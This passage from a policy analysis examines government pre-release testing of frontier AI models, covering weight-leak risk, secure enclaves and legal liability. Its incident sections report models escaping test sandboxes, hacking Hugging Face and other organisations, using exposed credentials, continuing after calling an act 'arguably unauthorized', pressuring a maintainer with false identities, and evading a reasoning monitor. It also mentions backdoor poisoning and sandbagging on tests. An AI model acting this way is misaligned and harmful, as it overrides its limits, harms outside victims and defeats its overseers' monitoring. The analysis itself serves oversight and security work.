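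It is harder to establish how free OpenAI was to refuse. OpenAI confirmed that it limited the preview at the government's request, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The claim that the request came from two particular White House offices rests on an unnamed source. So does The Information's account of a staff meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the preview the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

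OpenAI may have agreed because it had watched Anthropic lose two products. This is an inference, supported by the timing and by Altman's reasoning, which suggests he expected a refusal to cause delay. But OpenAI had been considering limited releases before the June controls. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a model similar to Mythos for a small group of companies. It might have staged the release of GPT-5.6 anyway, perhaps with partners it chose itself.

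Just Security reported that some observers suspected the government had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that theory, though it came before OpenAI's launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after its own launch.

Kessler's July testimony is firmer evidence about later releases. A congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that his bureau could restrict the spread of a company's models if the company ignored the voluntary route in the June 2026 order, and that developers now knew this. The framework remained formally voluntary, but after that answer a developer had to weigh the risk of export controls before declining to take part.

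## Mid-2026: what can leak when an outside agency holds a model

Kessler's answer gave developers a strong reason to let officials test their models before release, and any agency that tests a model acquires something that could leak. The June 2026 order left the details of its protections to the framework, and the law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise those details before opting in. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, described the review period as giving the government a pre-release copy of the model, though the order does not require developers to supply one.

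### What the protections must guard against

The order lists confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Confidentiality covers what officials learn from testing, such as when a company plans to release a model, how good it is, and which attacks get past its safeguards. A rival could use the release date to time its own launch, and a criminal would want the list of attacks. UK AISI gathers this kind of knowledge because it looks for weak points in several companies' safeguards. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. It can't leak how the companies it tests train their models, because they don't tell it.

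An agency that holds a model has to keep outsiders from stealing or altering it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that companies and governments pay too little attention to tampering. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An intruder who reached an agency's copy might weaken it so that officials underestimated the developer's original. The agency could detect this by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two models.

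Insider risk comes from people with authorized access, including staff, contractors and visiting experts. CAISI's evaluations can involve people from across the government.

Intellectual property protections must also cover people who use a secret without disclosing it. An official might use a developer's method after joining a rival company, or a government laboratory might apply it to its own model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They recommend giving each person only the part they need. Testers see few of these methods through an interface but may see many if they work beside the company's engineers.

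The order also mentions limits on use, which matter especially for the NSA. The agency's job includes breaking into foreign networks, so it might want to keep using a model it received for testing. Ropes & Gray also noted that developers from other countries may face objections at home if they submit models to an American intelligence agency.

### What a thief gets from each form of access

| What the tester holds | What a thief could take | What the developer can do afterwards |
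|---|---|---|
| Account on the public version | Use of the model, plus the tester's questions and answers | Cancel the account |
| Account on a reduced-safeguard version | The same, including answers that the public version would refuse | Cancel the account |
| Test results and safeguard designs | A guide to the model's weak points | Repair or redesign the safeguards |
| Release plans | Advance notice for rivals or investors | Change the plans |
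| Copy of the weights | The whole model, permanently | Nothing that recovers the model |

A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to use the model. The thief would also need to know its architecture, but might be able to work that out from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model was estimated to cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately.

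Stolen credentials are a smaller loss because the developer can cancel them, although it can't take back answers the model has already given. A rival could use those answers to train its own model, a method called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese companies had used distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Developers may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily, but Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that copiers can also buy conversations from third parties. A government tester's transcripts would also attract copiers because they contain expert questions and, often, answers without refusals. There would probably be too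 few transcripts to copy a whole model, but they might help a rival train a particular skill.

Losing a reduced-safeguard version of a model is more dangerous than losing the public version, but how much more depends on what the thief takes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that someone with stolen weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted model. Stealing a reduced-safeguard copy would mainly save that thief some work.

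A thief with only a password can't retrain the model, so the difference between the public version and a tester's account is much larger for him. He has to get past the public version's refusals and filters, and each failed attempt may alert the developer, while on a tester's account he gets an answer the first time. The developer also expects alarming requests from that account, so it would have to detect the theft from other signs, such as logins at strange hours or from a new place.

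### Leaks from outside holders

By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked beyond recovery by 2024. Both leaks came through outsiders the developer had given the model to. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

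In the spring of 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking skill. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had used the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the group guessed the model's web address, and Tom's Hardware reported that information from another data breach had helped them.

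Most of these details seem to come from Bloomberg's report. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the activity spread beyond a vendor's systems. Anthropic's statement is consistent with the main claim but does not confirm it, and the company does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. None of the reports suggests that anyone took the weights. If the account is right, Anthropic could end the misuse by cutting off the vendor's access, which would not have worked if the contractor had held a copy of the model.

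Government agencies have had worse losses. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. Attackers built one of the tools into the WannaCry ransomware, which according to RAND infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, which protected computers that had installed it from that tool. There is no similar fix for leaked weights. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing hacking material from the CIA, and a jury later convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking it.

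### Whether agencies guard secrets better than companies

RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what RAND recommends |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted transfer of weights, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder, two independent layers of security |
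| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights. Two are especially relevant to outside testing: extra copies with weaker protection and vendors with access to sensitive information. The experts largely agreed on the lower security levels (SLs) but not on the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

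One SL4 measure, a hardware limit on output, may suit a government test better than a commercial service. In a hypothetical case, the weights take up one terabyte and a device limits output to 10 kilobytes a second. About 25 testers could receive answers at once, at 400 bytes a second each, but copying the weights would take more than three years. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, partly because some feared they would severely harm legitimate use, but an agency with 25 testers needs much less speed than a company with millions of customers.

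RAND's conclusion about SL5 and a draft from an industry task force both support the argument that agencies guard secrets better than companies do. In the draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which means defending against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. They propose five levels of staff vetting, which they describe as the closest private companies can get to government clearances, but they are not sure it would be enough without the government's involvement.

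But the NSA and CIA had those same clearances and still failed to protect their own hacking tools. Big companies, including Google and Microsoft, have also suffered serious breaches. No comparable breach rates exist for agencies and companies, and officials told RAND that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. Agencies are probably better at vetting staff and isolating networks, but outsiders can't tell how much safer that makes a model.

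Even an agency much more secure than the developer adds to the total risk, because the developer keeps its own copy. Suppose the developer has a 5 percent chance of a breach in a year and the agency has a 0.5 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them loses the model is about 5.5 percent. The agency would do more good by using its skill to help protect the developer's copy. Banerjee and Aarne propose that teams from the intelligence agencies attack developers' systems to find weaknesses. If that cut the developer's risk from 5 to 4 percent, the total would be about 4.5 percent if the agency also held a copy, and 4 percent if it didn't.

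### Six holders

The number of copies matters as much as how well any one holder protects its copy. Suppose a developer, three agencies and two laboratories each hold the weights, and each has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 percent, compared with 2 percent if only the developer had a copy.

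Deleting the copies promptly would remove most of the added risk. If the five outside holders delete theirs after 30 days, and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the total risk falls to about 2.8 percent. There would need to be a way to check that the copies and any backups were gone. Deletion would help less if the risk was greatest during the transfer.

Correlation between breaches can raise or lower the total risk, depending on its cause. Suppose half of each holder's 2 percent risk comes from a flaw in security software that all six use, and an attacker who finds it can get into all of them. The chance of losing the weights at least once then falls from 11 to about 7 percent, because the breaches tend to happen together. Losing all six copies is hardly worse than losing one, since they are identical. If the shared flaw accounted for the whole 2 percent, the total risk would be 2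 percent.

But a link between holders can also create new risk. If they all hire a contractor whose systems give access to all of them, and this adds a 1 percent chance on top of their existing risks, the total rises to about 12 percent. The reported Mythos case looks more like this, since information from one breach seems to have helped with another. Correlation is also worse for secrets that differ between agencies, such as test questions and results, because an attacker who gets into six agencies learns more than one who gets into a single agency.

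### Hiding the questions from the developer

These numbers are a reason not to give agencies their own copies. The main argument for doing so is that an agency's test questions may also be secret, and testing through a developer's interface sends them to the developer's computers in readable form.

The developer could also train its model on the test questions, by accident or on purpose. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says a developer could also train its model to underperform on particular tests, or to behave safely only on those tests. A company that wanted to stay below the NSA's threshold would have an obvious reason to make its model underperform.

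When Google announced the trial that Trask and colleagues report, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) described the choice in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*: either the testers handed over their questions or the developer handed over its weights. Moving the model into a classified facility hides the questions from the developer but creates another copy of the weights. Contracts and promises not to keep logs can reduce the risk of testing through an interface, but the agency has to trust the company to honour them.

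To avoid this, the agency's staff could bring their questions to an isolated computer on the developer's premises. The weights would stay in the building, but the developer's employees would maintain the machine and might be able to record what the testers do. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues would have developers build secure areas to some of the US government's standards for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. Classified tests might be possible there, but the company's own security chief would certify the room, and an agency would probably insist on doing that itself.

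### How a secure enclave works

The other proposed solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. Both sides send their secrets into the enclave, and only the agreed results come out. Trask and colleagues explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures.
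2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. It also takes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints. The developer and the tester each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to run.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, both over encrypted connections.
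5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever is supposed to have it, and shuts down, which destroys the key.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the processor still has to work on readable data inside the enclave, and encrypts it again on the way out. The data's protection therefore depends on the chip and the software running inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues argue that if the software is sound, the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection.

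Each side may also want to hide its own code. A developer's program for running the model contains trade secrets, but a program the tester can't inspect could copy the tester's questions and send them out. The proposed solution is to let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the enclave checks that those parts use only basic operations from an approved list, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. No operation on the list could open a network connection.

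### What the enclave trials have shown

Staff from UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, ran an early trial, which they describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues). They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's questions. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that it protected no real secrets.

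Google's trial, which it announced in August 2026, protected a real model and real test questions. AVERI, an independent testing institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions, including some from AVERI on cyberattacks. The testers could not see the weights, and the design kept Google from seeing the questions or the answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model, though, and ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Google also found that rewriting the software that runs Gemini so AVERI could check all of it would be too much work, and AVERI accepted this. Google supplied the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the fingerprints, so the testers still had to trust Google a good deal, which an intelligence agency with classified questions might not be willing to do. The security firm CENSUS, which examined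 the same family of Google Cloud machines, found that the basic protections worked as intended, but it also found firmware that outsiders could not fully inspect and new points at which users had to trust the vendors.

A trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, came closer to frontier scale. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight chips and read the model's internal values during the test. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made this 33 to 38 percent slower. Their company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service Pour Demain used, but they break down the delay in useful detail.

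Most of the enclave's added delay arose because the tool that reads the model's internal values makes the processor send the chips many small instructions, and the enclave encrypts each exchange. The percentage also leaves out the delay from the tool itself. In the paper's timings for what appears to be another model, a normal run took 0.445 seconds, a run with the tool took 1.567, and a run with both the tool and the enclave took 2.168. Deep inspection inside an enclave took nearly five times as long as ordinary use, mainly because of the tool. That seems tolerable for a test lasting a few weeks.

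Pour Demain's trial used a very large model, GLM-5.1, but the model's weights are public, so the trial had no secret model to protect. An earlier trial protected real secrets on a small model, but no public trial has done so on a very large one. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of many enclaves, which they have not yet built. The earlier trial's researchers warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal information about the model.

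If testers can see a model's internal values and export enough of them, they may also be able to reconstruct parts of the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled channel that limits how much a tester could extract this way. NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data.

Hacking tests would be harder to run this way than a list of questions. The model needs a practice network to attack, which would have to be inside the enclave or connected to it without opening a way out. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave might help to contain a model, because if the model tried to change its own software, the fingerprint would change and the machine would stop. But they describe the chip as taking the fingerprints when the software loads, so it is not clear that it would detect a later change.

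Physical access is perhaps the biggest difficulty for classified work. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial AI chips do not count physical attacks among the threats they defend against. If the agency houses the enclave, it has physical access to the machine that holds the developer's weights. If the developer houses it, the agency's questions are exposed in the same way. Having a third party run the machine might be a workable compromise. Amazon and Microsoft already operate classified data centres for the US government, although no public account describes a test run this way.

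### The legal duties of secrecy

Where technical protection is not enough, developers have to rely on the law. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. It generally does not cover contractors, whose duties come mostly from their contracts. Because the act punishes disclosure, it would also be difficult to apply to an official whose poorly protected computer was hacked. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot sue under the act, although they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information.

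Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the government. Weights that a developer gave to an agency in confidence should easily qualify. Test results are less certain to qualify because the agency produced them itself, though it could withhold any parts that would reveal the company's secrets. A separate exemption covers the NSA's classified results, so the uncertainty mostly affects unclassified work like much of CAISI's. An exemption from public requests does not necessarily block a subpoena. Ropes & Gray warned companies that a court case might expose vulnerability data they had given to the order's new clearinghouse.

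A cooperative research and development agreement, a common contract between federal laboratories and companies, can close part of this gap. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets it receives from the company. It can also withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets had the company produced them. It is not public whether CAISI's agreements with developers take this form. None of these rules sets compensation for a leak.

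British law also exempts confidential and commercial information from public requests, but officials who withhold information because its release would cause commercial harm must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires the authorities that enforce it to protect companies' trade secrets and source code, and it goes further on security by requiring them to have adequate cybersecurity for the information they obtain. A developer that gives the US government a model under the June 2026 order would need a contract to get comparable protection.

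## July to October 2026: tests that harmed outsiders, and who answers for the damage

A test can harm people who have no connection with the developer or the tester, whereas a leak harms the developer whose model gets out. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skill, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and data. By October, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also reported that their models had hacked real organisations during tests, according to Johnson (2026), *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

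These developers were testing their own models, so the cases are only indirect evidence about tests that agencies run. But UK AISI had its own incident in the same month, which gives some idea of what changes when a government runs the test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking exercises, with the models' safeguards lowered to measure their full ability. The models got out of the closed test environment and searched the internet for answers to the exercises, which led them to Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the trouble. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

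| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model using internet access it should not have |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after models disrupt an internal service, and later resumes the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Models regain internet access |
| 11 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model carried it out |
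| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and data. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model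 with public weights.

In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials during the same incident to enter four accounts on four services run by other companies.

Hugging Face learned who was responsible ten days after the break-in, and OpenAI's tests ran for eight of those days. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI had records of its models' commands. Comparing the two could have identified the source by 16 July, but Hugging Face didn't know which developer to ask. In their accounts, neither company credits a government channel with making the connection.

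OpenAI offered Hugging Face a joint investigation and a place in its trusted access programme, which lets security teams use its models for defence. It also reported the software flaws its models had found, took the research model out of use and brought in outside reviewers. The July statement doesn't mention paying for the clean-up, although the companies may have settled that privately. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies wanted more information about what had happened. The technical report came out a month later.

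### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments had internet access, although Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that there was none.

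One organisation lost credentials and had several hundred rows of a live database exposed. Another, a security company, was affected after a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything and might never have found out without Anthropic's search. Anthropic offered them help with repairs.

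In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and nobody had detected for more than six months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also said that the model in one of the earlier incidents had deleted records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation in the September account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models, but it now concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. This change matters a good deal to a court because Irregular shared control of the test set-up, while Anthropic alone trained the models.

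Anthropic also tested several models in a simulation based on the incidents. Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

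The company then checked whether its monitors would have caught the real incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a test would have caught all but the Mythos 5 incident, where the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. New monitors that block actions during a test reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Catching an escape as it happens would also avoid delays like the one in the January case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. No one knows how many incidents remain undiscovered. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have happened over the summer, but gives no evidence to narrow the range.

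### When the tester was a government

On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

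The actions had begun on 25 July, so the institute detected them within about three days. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and later notified GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and the users its models had contacted. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that the institute briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day.

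That is much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the comparison makes UK AISI look better than it should. Its general security monitoring caught the activity because a model had used an anonymity network, and less conspicuous activity might have continued for longer. The institute had also chosen to allow internet access, which neither developer had meant to do in its July cases. The harmful actions came after OpenAI had publicly described the danger on 21 July. The institute acknowledges that it did not reassess the risk quickly enough as models improved.

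So a government tester can make the same kind of mistake as a developer. The main difference for a victim is that suing a government is harder than suing a company. The table compares the real cases with four hypothetical ones in the United States.

| Test | Who runs it | Where the model runs | Who lowers the safeguards | Who suffers the harm | Most likely claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Developer | Developer's computers | Developer | Third parties | Negligence, against the developer |
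| Anthropic, 2026 | Developer, in an environment built by a partner | Dedicated test computers | Developer | Third parties | Negligence, against either company |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Agency | Agency's test environment | Agency, with the developers' permission | Third parties | Negligence, against the British government |
| US agency uses an interface | Agency | Developer's computers | Developer, at the agency's request | Third party | Against the United States, the developer or both |
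| US agency uses its own copy | Agency | Agency's computers | Either | Third party | Against the United States; the developer may have a defence |
| Thief takes a US agency's copy | Agency | Agency's computers | Either | Developer, through the leak | Breach of contract, against the United States |
| Model damages a US agency's network | Agency | Agency's computers | Either | Agency | Breach of contract, against the developer |

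### Suing the developer

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss the law will compensate. The evidence that OpenAI was careless looks fairly strong. Its staff had seen a model access the internet in May, and it resumed the tests after the July disruption without understanding how far its models could reach. OpenAI could reply that the models used previously unknown software flaws, which no precaution would reliably have stopped. That reply is weaker for harm done after the warnings in May and early July, because monitoring could have caught the models even if the barrier failed.

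The type of loss is a bigger obstacle to compensation. Many American states don't let someone with no prior relationship to the defendant recover purely financial losses in negligence, and a hacked company's losses are often investigators' fees, staff time and missed business. Courts disagree about whether damaged data counts as damaged property, so the organisation whose records Claude deleted has a better chance of recovering its losses than one that only had to pay for an investigation.

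A victim's weak security can also reduce the award, because most states subtract the victim's share of the fault. A court that found a victim 30 percent at fault for a $1 million loss would usually award $700,000. Anthropic reported that its models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets a victim sue over purely financial loss, such as the cost of responding to an intrusion, if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. But the act covers people who *intentionally* get into a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended their models to attack practice targets, and Anthropic's staff thought their models could reach only practice targets.

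During the attack on Hugging Face, one model wrote that its action was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. If a person had written that, it would have been useful evidence for a prosecutor. But a model is not a person under the act, and a company's intent normally comes from its employees, so the victim would probably have to show that someone at the company knew what was happening and let it go on. The act also bars civil suits over negligently designed software, and a developer could invoke that bar against a claim that it had trained its model badly.

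### Suing the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by a law enforcement or intelligence agency. If the NSA had run the July test, it could have argued that this exception applied, although a victim could have answered that nobody had authorised an attack on Hugging Face. If CAISI had run it, the exception would probably not have protected its staff, because CAISI is neither kind of agency. They would still have had the defence that they did not intend the intrusion.

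To recover money, the victim would have to use the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The government is generally immune from suit, but the act makes it liable for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable. The victim must first file a claim with the agency and usually give it six months to respond. A judge then hears the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages. Since a model isn't an employee, the victim has to identify a person who was careless in setting up or watching the test.

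The act has several exceptions, and the most important for testing covers "discretionary functions". In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for this exception. The employee must have had a choice, with no specific rule dictating what to do, and the choice must have been the kind that involves weighing public policy. If both conditions are met, the government is immune, even if the employee chose badly.

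Three versions of the same accident show how much depends on these questions:

- Officials decide to allow internet access because it makes the test more realistic. They have weighed the value of better information against the risk to outsiders, so the government is probably immune. UK AISI made a choice of this kind.
- A binding agency rule requires a barrier between the test and the internet, and an employee ignores it. The employee had no choice under the rule, so the exception doesn't apply.
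- A technician means to block internet access and enters the wrong setting. Nobody weighed any policy, which helps the victim, but courts have differed over how to treat ordinary carelessness in carrying out a discretionary programme. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular was close to this.

The first of these accidents involved the most deliberate conduct, yet its victim has the weakest claim. Agencies also have a perverse incentive to keep their safety rules vague, because specific, binding rules take away their immunity.

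The act also doesn't cover injuries suffered in a foreign country, so a software maintainer in Germany could not sue under it. It doesn't cover negligence by contractors either. Private contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so a victim of a laboratory's test would often have to sue the contractor.

British law gives victims somewhat more recourse. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people can sue the government for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private employer. The act contains no general exception for discretionary functions, though judges are reluctant to question policy decisions. The maintainer targeted in UK AISI's test could in principle sue, but he refused the code and appears to have suffered no loss that would justify a claim.

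### When the developer supplied the model to an agency

A victim blocked from suing the government might sue the developer that supplied the model instead. The developer could then try the government contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). In that case, a Marine helicopter co-pilot drowned after a crash at sea because he couldn't open the escape hatch, and his father sued the manufacturer over the hatch's design. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government.

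An agency that asks for a model with certain filters switched off has arguably specified that part of the design, so the defence might work against a victim's complaint that the filters were off. It is much less likely to work against a complaint about how the developer trained the model, because the developer made those decisions for its commercial customers before the agency was involved. Courts have also disagreed about how far the defence extends beyond military equipment, so it is more doubtful for a CAISI test than for an NSA test.

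The duty to warn is useful because a developer that wants the defence has to tell the agency about any dangerous behaviour it knows of in the model. But a developer that failed to look for a danger it should have found can still use the defence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, similarly argues that legal protections written for military equipment can shield AI companies from liability for risks they should have anticipated. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, it proposes civil liability for companies that conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warnings.

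A developer may also want the government to promise to pay any claims against the developer. Federal agencies usually can't make such an open-ended promise, because they may not commit money that Congress has not provided. An exception is Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, which lets certain departments indemnify a contractor against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks when this would help the national defence. The indemnity covers claims that insurance doesn't, but excludes losses caused by the wilful misconduct or bad faith of the contractor's senior managers.

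An indemnity is much better for a victim than a contractor defence, which ends the claim. Under an indemnity, the victim can still claim and the government pays. But an indemnity requires a contract connected with national defence and an official willing to call the test unusually hazardous, and a voluntary memorandum may not meet those requirements.

### When the developer is the victim

If a developer's model leaks from an agency, the criminal ban on officials disclosing trade secrets doesn't entitle the developer to damages. The developer could instead argue that the government took its property, and that the Constitution therefore requires fair compensation.

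*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to register its pesticides, and the agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that whether the government had taken them depended on what it had promised when it received them. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data a company marked as secret, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that promise. After 1978 the law specified how the agency might use and disclose companies' data, so Monsanto could not claim compensation for uses it had known of when it applied.

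The wording of any promise to an AI developer therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model after the agency promises in writing to use it only for testing, and the NSA then uses it to break into foreign networks. The developer has a reasonable claim for compensation. If the developer had accepted terms that allowed "other national security purposes", it would probably have no claim.

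This argument fits theft badly, because a taking is normally something the government does on purpose or as the direct result of an authorised act, and failing to keep hackers out is neither. The developer could claim negligence, but decisions about how much to spend on computer security are often discretionary. People whose personal records hackers stole from the US Office of Personnel Management obtained a $63 million settlement in 2022, but they had sued under the Privacy Act, which protects individuals and not companies.

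A contract is the developer's best protection. It could set a security standard, require prompt notice of a breach and fix an amount of compensation in advance. Agreeing on the amount in advance would help both sides, because no one has a good way to value a stolen frontier model. The cost of training it is a poor guide to how much the developer loses when a rival can run it for free. An agency could sign such a contract only if it had the legal authority and the money to pay the agreed amount, which could be in the billions.

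The contract should also cover damage to the agency. If a borrowed model wrecks a government network, the agency could sue the developer for negligence, but the developer would reply that the agency asked for a dangerous model and chose where to run it.

### Europe's division between victims and regulators

Article 57(12) of the European Union's AI Act deals with some of these problems more simply. It applies to "regulatory sandboxes", programmes in which companies develop and test AI systems under a national authority's supervision. (Testers also use "sandbox" to mean a closed computer environment.) A participating company remains liable under ordinary law for any damage its experiments cause to third parties. But if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the act.

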